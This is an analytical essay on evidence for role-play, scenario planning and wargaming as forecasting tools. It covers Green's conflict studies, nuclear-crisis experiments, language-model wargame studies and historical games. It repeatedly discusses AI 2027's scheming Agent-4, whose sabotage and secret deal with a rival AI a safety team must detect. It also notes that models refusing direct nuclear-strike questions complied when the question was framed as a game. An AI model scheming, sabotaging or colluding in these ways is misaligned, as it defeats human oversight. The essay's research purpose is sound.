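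Relying on precedent can also go wrong. In September 2011, the tournament asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. Such clashes had happened in about 20% of four-month periods, so the best forecasters started there and lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which counted. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question (lower is better), about what a constant forecast of 15% would have earned. Untrained people working alone scored 1.31, equivalent to a constant forecast of about 19%. This one result doesn't show that the trained teams' method was bad, since events with a 15% chance should happen sometimes.

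The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and many of them had clear precedents. Forecasters have far fewer precedents for judging whether an AI company will lose control of a system like Agent-4, so probability training would probably help them less. Whether scenario training would then help more is unknown.

### Acting out real conflicts

In a role-play, each person only has to imagine what one side will do. Kesten Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) tested whether this produces better forecasts of what people in real conflicts decide.

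Green used real disputes whose outcomes were known, disguised most of them, and gave participants a list of possible decisions that included the actual one. Some students read about a dispute and picked the most likely decision. Game theorists, who study strategic choice mathematically, did the same by email. Other students acted out the dispute.

In one case, based on a nurses' strike, each group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. The students read their roles and then a description of the dispute. They introduced themselves in character and negotiated, and if they couldn't agree within 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help. At the end, they matched their agreement to a decision on the list. Of the 22 groups, 18 reached or expected the decision the real nurses and managers had made.

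*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three disputes to five earlier ones and combined the results. The figures are percentages of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | What the parties had to settle | Random guess | Students' own judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists Protest | Whether the Dutch government gives in to artists who want financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
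| 55% Pay Plan | Whether American football players strike over revenue, and for how long | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Distribution Channel | Whether supermarkets will sell a manufacturer's appliances | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telco Takeover | Whether one telephone company buys another, and on whose terms | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Zenith Investment | Whether a steel company buys no new plants, one or two | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
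| Personal Grievance | How an employee and her manager settle her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Water Dispute | Whether Iraq attacks Syria over river water or Syria releases more | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses Dispute | How striking nurses and their managers settle | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-play average comes from 105 forecasts, the game theorists' from 101 and the other students' from 354. (*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), an earlier working paper, gives 102 and 357 forecasts for the last two groups, and 32% for the students.) The averages weight each conflict equally. Weighting each forecast equally instead gives about 63% for role-play and 29% for each of the other groups, so the conclusion is the same.

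These results surprised people. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong asked 77 audience members how accurate they expected each method to be. The median guesses were 30% for students' judgement, 40% for role-play and 50% for game theorists. But the game theorists barely beat random guessing, and those who had more experience or spent longer on the task did no better than the others.

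Running several role-plays of the same conflict and taking the most common result worked even better, because the groups often made different mistakes. The most common result was right in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. It was wrong only for Artists Protest, where most groups still chose something close to what happened.

Green also considered that a wrong forecast could still be useful. For example, a steel company's supplier who expected an order for one plant would be better prepared for an order for two than a supplier who expected no order. Five people rated the usefulness of every option from 0 to 10. Role-play forecasts averaged 6.6, game theorists' forecasts 4.3, and random choices 4.1.

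Green and Armstrong also asked experts to use *structured analogies*. The experts listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar they were, and noted which of the possible decisions each one pointed to. Forecasts made this way were right about 45% of the time, better than experts' unaided judgement but worse than role-play.

The accuracy of role-play forecasts seems to depend on people interacting. In a test that Green and Armstrong reported in 2011, people who thought carefully about each side's position without acting it out were right about a third of the time, little better than guessing. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right about 60% of the time. A single author imagining how Beijing would respond to OpenBrain is in much the same position as the people who only thought about the roles.

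### How far the role-play results reach

The sample is only eight conflicts, and the 105 forecasts don't make it larger because many of them are about the same dispute. But role-play was more accurate than the game theorists in all eight. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The size of the advantage is much less certain, because role-play's accuracy ranged from 29% to 90% and Green chose conflicts partly because information about them was easy to get.

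Green's first study also included a sixth case, about a drug company's board deciding what to do about a controversial product. Game theorists were right 84% of the time, role-players 76%, and students using their own judgement 34%. Green later left the case out because no one played the consumers, who were the other side in the dispute. Adding it to the other eight cases would raise the game theorists' average to 37% and role-play's to 63%, so leaving it out made role-play's lead over the game theorists look somewhat larger. The case is relevant to *AI 2027*, where the decisive vote also takes place in a committee that doesn't include the people who would suffer from a mistake.

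In separate commentaries, Ido Erev and colleagues and Paul Goodwin suggested that game theorists might do better on other types of conflict. In response, Green chose the three new disputes to match the kinds that game theorists had themselves tried to predict. The game theorists' average accuracy rose from 26% on the earlier five disputes to 39% on the new three, but role-play averaged 63%. The economist Herbert Gintis told Green that predicting individual conflicts is "not what game theory is good at".

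The game theorists may not have used much game theory. For the first study, Green emailed 558 addresses and got usable answers from 21 people, who spent about 40 minutes on each conflict. Five economics students read the game theorists' explanations and rated how far they had applied game theory, and the average rating was 2.2 out of 10. The comparison shows how well game theorists do when asked for a quick forecast, which is what many clients would get, but it doesn't test carefully built game-theory models.

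Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued that the design favoured the game theorists. They were experienced volunteers, they could take as long as they liked, and they knew that Green would publish their names. Many of the role-players were students who happened to be in class. Armstrong was not neutral, however. He had written several of the conflict descriptions and supplied much of the earlier data. He also disclosed that, with the editor's permission, he had promised Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green answered the reviewers' substantive concerns reasonably. He expected the reviewers to reject it because it challenged their beliefs. He did ask people who believed in game theory to repeat the study, but as of 2005 Green knew of no comparison of these methods by anyone but himself and Armstrong.

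Role-play also had more people working on each forecast. In the eight conflicts, 492 people produced the 105 role-play forecasts, almost five per forecast, and some groups took an hour. Students using their own judgement often worked alone for 15 to 30 minutes. A fairer comparison would give five students an hour to discuss the dispute without roles. The number of people alone probably doesn't explain the result, since pooling the game theorists' answers gave the right decision in only three conflicts. Cost doesn't explain it either, since Green estimated that a role-play with six students costs about as much as one game theorist's forecast.

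The list of possible decisions is a more serious limitation for using role-play on advanced AI. A random guess was right 28% of the time because the real answer was always on the list. Green or Armstrong drew up six of the eight lists after the conflicts had ended. People forecasting a new conflict would have to think of the options themselves, and might miss the one that happens. Most people's lists would omit many of the important choices in *AI 2027*, such as the secret deal between the American and Chinese AIs.

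The conflicts were also familiar. A student who has never led a union still knows what it is like to feel underpaid and what happens when a negotiation goes badly. Even the dispute between Iraq and Syria was about neighbours, water and threats. Green's results are a good reason to use role-play for the human parts of an AI scenario, such as how a president, a company's board and a rival government would react to a theft. They don't show that someone can play Agent-4 accurately, because nobody knows what such a system would want. Role-play also can't test technical assumptions, such as how quickly AI speeds up research, because players can't find that out by negotiating.

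Role-plays could also supply probabilities, which Green's right-or-wrong scoring didn't use. Armstrong describes a test based on a real negotiation over royalties between a forecasting institute and a publisher. Only 12% of people using their own judgement expected the contract to be cancelled, but 42% of the role-plays ended that way. The most common role-play result was an agreement, but the real contract was cancelled. A negotiator who looked only at the most common result would have missed a large risk. This is a single case, but it suggests that organisers should run a game many times and report how often each outcome occurs.

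### Effects on decisions

Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, got a good forecast from role-play but ignored it because its executives didn't believe it. In 1999, the government split its remaining generating company into three competitors. Contact's executives wanted to know how the new market would behave, so they played the generators' managers in a series of trading simulations. The results differed so much from the executives' beliefs that the executives set them aside. Contact suffered for this, and one of its managers later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

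Many scenario planners would say that the experiments on forecasting are the wrong test of their methods. In notes of a conversation published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2016), George Wright, who studies scenario methods, says they aren't designed to produce predictions anyone can score. Kokotajlo and colleagues can't use this defence, because they were aiming at predictive accuracy. Planners who do use it need evidence that their methods improve decisions.

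Wright concludes in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* that expert judgement, statistical models and prediction markets all have basic weaknesses for rare, important events, and that scenario planning has problems there too. In *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, Wright and Goodwin examine how scenario planners can fall into biases and propose changes to the method.

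Scenario planning may protect against *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when someone describes the same outcomes in another way, for instance as lives saved instead of lives lost. An official might approve a security plan that "keeps 80% of the model weights safe" but reject one that "loses 20% of them". In an experiment published in 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning reduced framing bias and improved decision quality compared with more traditional planning tools. This is encouraging, and more relevant to planners than a test of forecasting, but the business case was invented for the experiment, so nobody can check whether the choices would have turned out well.

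Phadnis (2014) studied experts judging long-term investments in their own field. These experts are closer to the people who use scenarios at work. Using a scenario changed their judgement of an investment, and the size of the change depended on how confident they had been beforehand. After using several scenarios, they preferred more flexible options. Phadnis also notes that researchers had done little to test whether scenario planning affects planners' judgement.

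Greater flexibility isn't always worth its cost, although scenario planners usually hope for it. Suppose a government building a secure data centre can pay an extra $1 billion for a design that it could cancel halfway, saving $5 billion. The flexible design pays off on average if the chance of cancelling is above 20%. If the chance is really 10%, but an official has spent a day imagining reasons to cancel and now puts it at 30%, the official will waste money on flexibility. Tetlock's results suggest that this could easily happen. We can't tell from their preference for flexibility alone whether the experts in Phadnis's study chose better or worse after using the scenarios.

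Scenarios can also make an organisation less willing to change. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* analyses an unsuccessful exercise using psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann's theory of stressful decisions. In their theory, people who see serious risks in every option and have no hope of finding a better one relieve the stress by putting off the decision, passing it to someone else or exaggerating the merits of what they already do. A scenario exercise can show managers that their present strategy will fail without giving them an alternative they believe in. They may then hold on to it more firmly than before. A frightening AI scenario could have the same effect if it offers readers no action that seems likely to work. This is one practical reason to include a second, more hopeful ending, as long as readers can see how to get there.

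To test whether companies that plan this way do better, René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum rated companies' foresight practices in 2008, including how well the practices matched each company's needs, and compared the ratings with the companies' results in 2015. The better-prepared companies were more profitable and grew faster in market value. The seven-year gap makes it less likely that these companies planned well simply because good results had given them money to spend on planning.

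But nobody assigned the companies their practices at random. A company with capable managers is likely to plan carefully, make good products, hire well and control its costs, so it could do better even if the planning were useless. Foresight also covers much more than scenarios, including watching for new technologies and rivals, and a comparison of whole companies can't separate the effects of these activities. A large company could get better evidence by randomly assigning scenario planning to some of its divisions, recording each division's decisions, and comparing the results several years later.

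## Wargames run as experiments, with people and with language models

Researchers can also use random assignment in a wargame. They run the same game many times, change one assumption in half of the runs, keep everything else as similar as they can, and compare the results. If they assign players to the two versions at random, any difference too large to be luck must come from the changed assumption.

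For example, Kokotajlo and colleagues had to pick a month for the theft of OpenBrain's weights, and they picked February. Suppose 100 groups play the committee that votes on Agent-4. Fifty groups read that the theft happened in February and 50 that it happened in June. In the February version 20 groups shut Agent-4 down, and in the June version 30 do, a difference of 20 percentage points. The standard error measures how much luck typically shifts such a difference:

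√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.098, or about 10 percentage points

The true difference is probably within two standard errors of 20 points, which means between just above 0 and just under 40. The choice of February is still arbitrary, but the researchers now have a rough estimate of how much it affects the results.

A single game can't provide that estimate. If one group shuts Agent-4 down, the reason could be the date of the theft, a persuasive player or a lucky dice roll. Playing each version once hardly helps, because the two games would end differently half the time even if every group had a 50% chance of shutting Agent-4 down regardless of the date. Human games about AGI also tend to vary between sessions, and without a controlled comparison nobody can tell which part of the set-up was responsible.

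### Experiments on nuclear crises

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used this approach to study how cyber operations affect the risk of nuclear war. Its 580 players faced a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. Some groups learned that their own nuclear command system had a cyber weakness, some that they could hack the other side's system, some both and some neither. Schneider told The Record that she generally puts four to six people in a group and gives them cabinet roles, such as head of state or finance minister.

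The team tested three ideas: that uncertainty about technology makes states strike first, that it makes them hold back, and that certainty makes them attack the other side's nuclear forces more aggressively. Groups that feared a weakness in their own systems had no immediate incentive to strike first. Groups that were too confident in their ability to hack the enemy posed a greater danger, because they planned more aggressive attacks on its forces. Over time, fear of a weakness also encouraged groups to automate a nuclear launch or delegate launch authority in advance.

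If the groups averaged five people, there were about 116 of them. A comparison between two halves of the sample would then have a margin of error of up to ±18 percentage points, so the experiment could miss a moderate effect. It is even less informative about rare events. Even if none of the 116 groups had launched a first strike, the true chance could be as high as 2.5%, which is a large risk for nuclear war. Other researchers can add to the sample using the materials the Hoover Institution publishes for running the game.

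"Tailored" nuclear weapons are designed to produce particular effects, such as a small explosion or an electromagnetic pulse. Strategists have long disagreed about whether these weapons make the world more stable or less. *Evidence of the unthinkable*, by Andrew Reddie and Bethany Goldblum, compares a game with a survey to see what each could contribute to the question. In a survey, someone can approve a small nuclear strike without having to deal with the enemy's reply. Peter Rautenbach, writing for the European Leadership Network, argues that games produce more realistic data because players' choices have consequences.

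That seems plausible, but a difference between game and survey results doesn't show which is closer to the truth, since no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. Players also have a bias towards action that real leaders don't share. A president might spend a week of a real crisis waiting, but few players want to spend an afternoon that way, because they have come to play.

### Students, officials and leaders

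Leaders almost never play in these experiments, so researchers rely on students, officers or retired officials. How much this matters depends on what the researchers want to measure. Suppose 10% of real leaders would order a strike in one version of a crisis and 20% in another, while 40% and 50% of students would. Using students greatly overestimates how often leaders would strike in both versions, but it still gives the correct 10-point difference between them. The comparison fails only if the change between versions affects students and leaders differently. For example, students might panic over a hacked command system because they don't know, as an admiral might, that it has backups.

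Some organisers recruit experienced players to avoid this. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a randomised trial in 2023 with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* concluded that the balance of AI capabilities between two rivals probably won't affect how great they think the risk of escalation is, but will change how they choose between military responses.

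Experience helps less when the problem is new. Retired officials know how a cabinet argues, but they learned this before anyone had to decide what to do about a system like Agent-4. Students did well in Green's role-plays, though those disputes were more familiar. The best check would be to run both versions of the game with students and with officials. If the change had a similar effect on two such different groups, it would be more likely to affect leaders the same way.

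### Language models as players

Measuring one assumption to within 20 percentage points might take 500 people. League and Dawson (2026) estimate in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that language models can play hundreds of games in hours, while people would need months to play dozens. With 1,000 runs of each version, the margin of error in the theft example would fall from 19 points to about 4.

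*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames and reported that military organisations had begun using language models in open-ended games, where players describe their actions in ordinary language.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was one of two studies from that year that set the pattern for later work. It had language models run eight fictional nations and choose actions from a list. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

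*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis over Taiwan. Teams advised the US president on how to respond and when to let a new AI-enabled weapon fire. The researchers randomly varied what teams read about the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. In the second move, teams learned that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and they advised the president again.

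The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but the models differed from the experts on many individual actions and could be more aggressive. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a model to compare how a cautious president and a reckless one would act. These models are now far out of date, so the two studies are more useful for their designs than for their results.

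Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and got more alarming results. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers through a series of crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and then chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. According to Payne, the models wrote about 760,000 words of reasoning. There were only 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of them (95%), and 16 (76%) included threats of strategic nuclear attack.

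### Where the escalation comes from

Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, expected similar results when they had models play two nuclear powers in a border dispute. In their first game, the two sides made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the crisis ended without even a demonstration. In the third, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear war.

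They suggest that models escalate because of the goals a game gives them, and that earlier studies may have measured the effects of the games more than the tendencies of the models. They say they can't be sure, because they ran each version only a few times. Their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways: players could set their own goals, and they described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The instruction to win may lead to nuclear use only when Red also has the new weapons. Testing this would require a game with the instruction but without the weapons.

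Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer another plausible explanation based on the texts that models learn from. Strategists have written a lot about threats and resolve but much less about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after a few strikes. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private, so a model that learns from public documents would be trained mostly on the threats.

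Payne suspects that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method based on people's ratings of a model's answers, also contributes. But the most escalatory model in Rivera and colleagues' study was the only one without this training, as a Stanford HAI policy brief emphasises. One model isn't enough to settle the question, and the two studies used different games.

The details of a game's instructions can matter a great deal. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) added two simple, non-technical measures to an earlier study's game and substantially reduced escalation. This result is encouraging for anyone who wants a calmer AI adviser, but it is also a reason for caution when using the game to predict a war, because small design choices can change the outcome.

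League and Dawson propose an experiment to separate two of these possible causes. Researchers would use one version of one model and one scenario, and vary only the goals (own or assigned) and the moves (free or chosen from a menu), which are the two differences from Payne's game. That gives four combinations, and a few hundred runs should be enough. The model version needs to stay the same because a company might update its model halfway through a study.

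*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) comes close to a controlled experiment. Nine models play a country competing for a fictional resource called "oranium", and choose a level of pressure from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch nuclear weapons). The researchers fix the earlier rounds, so a model's choice in round 10 can't depend on what it did before, and they change only the language of the prompt.

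The study also shows that framing can affect whether a model answers. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model's decision to launch in a game is therefore weak evidence of what it would recommend to an official who asked directly.

### Can models stand in for people?

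Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games played entirely by models as wargames. In their view, a wargame is a way to study how humans think under pressure, so a game without humans can only teach people about language models. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, goes further and doubts that models will ever conduct matrix games as experts do. Cohen argues that human players make more realistic decisions because they forget things, hold grudges against the facilitator and care about survival.

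"Ever" is too strong. Someone could tell a model to forget half its briefing or resent a rival and then test whether it behaves as forgetful or resentful people do. Lamparth and colleagues' result with pacifists and sociopaths suggests that models in 2024 would have failed such a test, but newer ones might pass.

League and Dawson reply that people and AI systems will increasingly make real decisions together, so a realistic game has to include both. This matters especially for *AI 2027*, where the president's advisers rely on AI and Agent-4 is one of the main actors. A language model can reasonably play the president's AI adviser, because officials might use a similar model in a real crisis, but it's harder to justify having one play Agent-4. The model's portrayal of a scheming AI would probably be based on stories and arguments about AI risk, and might not resemble what a more capable system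 with different goals would do.

### The demand for a safety case

In September 2025, Glenn Matlin, Mark Riedl and their colleagues called for more research on the safety of wargames that use language models. *Position* (Matlin, 2026), which Riedl co-wrote, argues that no such game should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable *safety case*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It is auditable if outsiders can check it.

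The main concern is that a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. Matlin and Riedl name five ways such games can fail. The examples here apply these five types of failure to a game based on *AI 2027*.

| Failure mode | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | Officials who already want to keep using Agent-4 run a game that supports them, then present the result as independent analysis |
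| Adjudication opacity | The AI referee rules that Agent-4's sabotage goes unnoticed, and nobody can find out why |
| Role collapse | The models playing the president, the safety team and Beijing all begin to reason alike |
| Escalation-through-adjudication | Both governments make cautious moves, but the referee describes consequences that push them towards war |
| Failure of strategic imagination | No player thinks of an unusual move, such as the secret deal between the American and Chinese AIs |

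There is already some evidence for several of these failures. The pacifists and sociopaths who made the same choices look like a case of role collapse. Epstein found that AI referees can give different rulings on the same move, so the reasons they give may not fully explain any one ruling. League and Dawson also ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. The model was apparently reproducing history instead of responding to its situation, which is a failure of imagination.

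Matlin and Riedl's position is stricter than Panda and Reddie's. Panda and Reddie don't want models to replace human players, but would let them write scenarios, help referees judge unusual moves and analyse the notes afterwards. Matlin and Riedl's rule would require a safety case even for a game with only human players, if a model helped to settle the results and the game then informed policy. That is sensible when a referee's ruling could decide the outcome, but would be excessive for a model that only tidies up the notes, provided someone checks them.

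Human games can also fail in most of these ways. The controllers in Millennium Challenge 2002 scripted parts of the result, and no safety case stopped them. League and Dawson reasonably argue that people should judge AI players against human players, not against perfection. But models carry an additional risk, because a flaw in one popular model could affect every game that uses it, across ministries, whereas human referees at least make different mistakes. Matlin and Riedl recommend using open-ended wargames for now to stress-test the AI systems that influence decisions, and League and Dawson want to do much the same.

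### What thousands of runs can measure

Supporters of automated games also have a good answer to the complaint that scenarios rest on arbitrary assumptions. With enough runs, they can measure how sensitive a result is to each assumption. Suppose a team has ten doubtful yes-or-no assumptions about *AI 2027*, such as whether the theft succeeds and whether the president nationalises OpenBrain. The team can play 1,000 games, flipping a coin for every assumption at the start of each game, rather than run each of the 1,024 possible combinations many times. The theft will succeed in about half of the games, and each of the other nine assumptions will also split the games roughly in half.

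This estimates all ten average effects, each with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The same experiment with people in groups of five would take 5,000 players. With the estimates, the team could spend its time on the two or three assumptions that change the ending most. It would need more runs to find out which assumptions matter only in combination, as the new weapons and the order to win might in League and Dawson's game.

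Other people could also repeat the work. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that wargames are now costly and opaque, and that cheaper ones would bring more diverse ideas into foreign policy. IQT, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, has built a platform that can run open-ended games with any language model, according to *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025). A critic who suspected that a result depended on one company's model could therefore rerun the game with another.

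The team should also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the language of the prompt or the order of the options. If switching from English to Japanese changes the ending as much as a successful theft does, the game is a poor guide to how much the theft matters. This check is impractical in most human games but very easy with models.

### Precision and accuracy

As League and Dawson point out, running a language model more often doesn't remove its biases, just as rerunning RAND's model couldn't have corrected its figure for aircraft at night. For the share of games that end in some way, the average squared error is

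bias² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

where *p* is the chance of that ending in the game, *n* is the number of runs, and the bias is the difference between *p* and the real chance. Suppose a real committee would have a 20% chance of shutting Agent-4 down, but the simulated committee does so 60% of the time. After 25 runs the typical error is about 41 percentage points, and after 1,000 it is still 40.

A result that survives every change to the assumptions can also be wrong. In the Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia regardless of the assumptions, a sign that the model's output did not depend on the game. Similarly, a model trained on many stories about AI takeovers might end every game about Agent-4 with a takeover. Changing models may not help much, because most of them were trained on similar texts.

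To find biases like these, researchers need to compare the game with something outside it. League and Dawson suggest mathematically optimal play, historical crises and human players. But people don't play optimally, models may remember how a historical crisis ended, and human players may not behave like leaders. *GPS-Bench* (2026) tests whether simulated actors and consequences match the historical record of real policies. It cites a review of 35 studies that used language models to simulate groups of people. In 15 of them, the only check was whether the results looked plausible.

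Nobody has a historical record of systems like Agent-4. If humanity's survival in 1,000 games usually depended on whether the safety team detected the sabotage, that would be a good reason to study how well people can detect a deceptive AI. This would require testing real AI systems, because in the game the referee decides whether the team detects the sabotage.

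## Past wargames and scenarios compared with later events

Supporters of wargaming often cite a few games about wars and pandemics that later happened as evidence that the method works. Most of these games matched events less closely than popular accounts suggest, and the people in charge made little use of the results.

### The Pacific War

Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College played more than 300 games, many against "Orange", the college's name for Japan. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in World War II, later said that officers had played out a war with Japan in so many ways "that nothing that happened during the war was a surprise", except kamikaze attacks. Navy Matters' *War Games* (2013) relies on this remark, as do many arguments for more wargaming.

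Taken literally, the remark is wrong, since the attack on Pearl Harbor and the range of Japanese torpedoes both surprised the fleet. The remark is also weak evidence that wargames can predict events. If an event has only a 5% chance of occurring in any one game, the chance that it occurs at least once in 100 games is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Officers who played that many games would have seen almost everything that later happened, but also many events that never did.

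That familiarity was probably still valuable. Historians credit the games with helping to persuade planners that a dash across the Pacific to the Philippines would fail. Planners turned to a slower advance from one island base to the next, which is roughly how the navy fought. *Promise Unfulfilled*, a history of educational wargaming in the Marine Corps, reports that senior navy leaders also praised the college's tactical game for preparing officers.

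The Japanese games before the Battle of Midway are remembered as a warning that an arrogant admiral ignored. In May 1942, Japanese commanders spent four days aboard the battleship *Yamato* playing through their plan to capture the island. In the usual story, the American player sent land-based bombers against the Japanese carriers, and the umpire rolled nine hits, enough to sink *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Admiral Ugaki, who ran the game, reduced the hits to three, so *Akagi* survived, and *Kaga* came back for a later game. A month later, American aircraft destroyed both ships. The US Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1* gives a stronger version, in which the American player did exactly what Nimitz later did and the umpire ruled it "impossible".

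*You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), by Naval War College Museum curator Rob Doane, casts doubt on the story. The story comes from one witness, the pilot Mitsuo Fuchida, who published it in 1951 for Japanese readers critical of their wartime leaders. No records of the game survive, and historians have found that other claims Fuchida made were false, including that he attended the Japanese surrender aboard the USS *Missouri*.

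Even if Fuchida was right about the ruling, Ugaki had a good reason for it. In the real battle, B-17 bombers from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers from high altitude, and all of them missed. Dive bombers from American carriers did the damage. The dice had therefore produced roughly the right losses for the wrong reason, and a staff that relied on the result might have prepared for the wrong kind of attack. Fuchida's more serious charge is that Ugaki overruled the umpires often enough for every operation to succeed. If so, the staff could have learned very little from the game, regardless of the dice result for the bombers.

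### Vietnam

The Pentagon ran the SIGMA games on Southeast Asia between 1962 and 1967. In SIGMA I-64, played from 6 to 9 April 1964, three teams of about 15 people made two moves under free adjudication, according to the catalogue entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*. In the game, the American team bombed North Vietnam to make it stop supporting the insurgency in the South.

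In *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*, Harold Ford, a CIA officer who was there, writes that the game ended with North Vietnam still fighting effectively in the South despite heavy bombing. The Americans could expand the war and risk bringing in China, or back down and lose credibility. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, angrily claimed that someone had rigged the game. More senior officials played SIGMA II-64 that September, with a similarly depressing result. The United States began sustained bombing in March 1965, and North Vietnam kept fighting.

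The Vietnam games are the most impressive of the cases on their central question. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, emphasise that the series kept producing the same answer even when the players, rules and scenarios changed. But with free adjudication, that answer depended heavily on what the referees believed about North Vietnam's determination. The director of a 1964 game wrote that the North could probably absorb any punishment South Vietnam could then inflict by air and commando raids. The referees were right about the North, but LeMay's suspicion was still reasonable, and repeated games run by people with the same beliefs provide less confirmation than they seem to.

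Some other claims for SIGMA are weaker. The Hoover Institution (2024) reports that the games accurately predicted the dates when the US would start bombing and land marines at Da Nang. In SIGMA II-64, however, the staff gave the players an opening scenario that included the president's order to send marines, dated 26 February 1965. The real president approved the landing on that date, but the players hadn't predicted it. The staff had probably seen the military's contingency plans. By the end of the game, the American players were preparing to land troops in North Vietnam and bomb targets in China, neither of which happened.

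The Hoover Institution also credits the games with predicting unrest at home, but at least part of this warning came from people criticising one of them. The report on SIGMA I-64 did say that the policy would need strong public support, but two CIA officers who had played in the game complained to their director that it had "seriously underestimated" the influence of American public opinion.

Some officials took the results seriously. George Ball, the under secretary of state, asked his superior why the government was considering air attacks after a game had shown that they wouldn't work. LeMay, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and defence secretary Robert McNamara dismissed the games. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to President Johnson. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) reports that Robert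 Johnson, a State Department official who led a related study, believed the president had probably read the findings.

It is unclear how much the games added to what officials already knew. Robert Johnson's group of intelligence officers had taken about two weeks to conclude, by ordinary analysis, that bombing probably wouldn't work. They reported this on 19 March 1964, more than two weeks before SIGMA I-64. But they couldn't suggest another strategy that might have prevented a communist victory. Policymakers who refused to accept such a victory felt they had no alternative, so a correct forecast of failure didn't change their choice.

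### Ukraine

In the two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a team at Marine Corps University spent four days gaming the first days of an invasion. *The Wargame Before the War* (Lacey, Barrick and Barrick, 2022) compared the game with the real war on its fifth day. Much like the real Russian forces, the Russian player had advanced on Kyiv to force a quick surrender, sent a tank army past Kharkiv towards the Dnieper River, and made the fastest progress out of Crimea.

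These matches are less surprising than they look, because public satellite images had shown where Russia was massing its troops and newspapers had printed maps of the likely routes weeks earlier. It was much harder to predict how well the Russians would fight, and the game was badly wrong about the air war. Its Russian players had virtually wiped out Ukraine's air force by the third day, but the real Ukrainian air force was reportedly still flying more than 30 sorties a day on the fifth, partly because Russia had spread its missiles over many kinds of target. Lacey and colleagues acknowledged this difference and warned against using wargames for prediction, but they also wrote that the game had matched some Russian moves with "uncanny accuracy".

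That apparent success gave the team the confidence to run a second game looking a year ahead, which they described in the Modern War Institute's *Wargaming a Long War* (2022). They began it expecting Russia to wear down Ukraine's army and occupy the whole country within about four months, but they corrected that assumption after testing Russia's options and concluding that it lacked the forces. They then predicted an indefinite stalemate unless the two sides negotiated, with Ukraine unable to retake the territory it had lost.

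They were right about Russia's limits but underestimated what Ukraine could do. Ukraine retook most of the Kharkiv region in September 2022 and the city of Kherson in November. The stalemate they expected better describes 2023. They also wrote that they couldn't rule out a rapid Ukrainian collapse and that it might be time to discuss a clear Ukrainian victory, so almost any outcome would have matched something they had written.

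The university ran these games to educate officers, and nobody has shown that they influenced a decision about the war. The team thought officials would have been less surprised by the invasion if they had played the first game at the Pentagon or the White House. That may be true, but the game might also have led them to expect Ukraine to lose its air force in three days.

### Crimson Contagion

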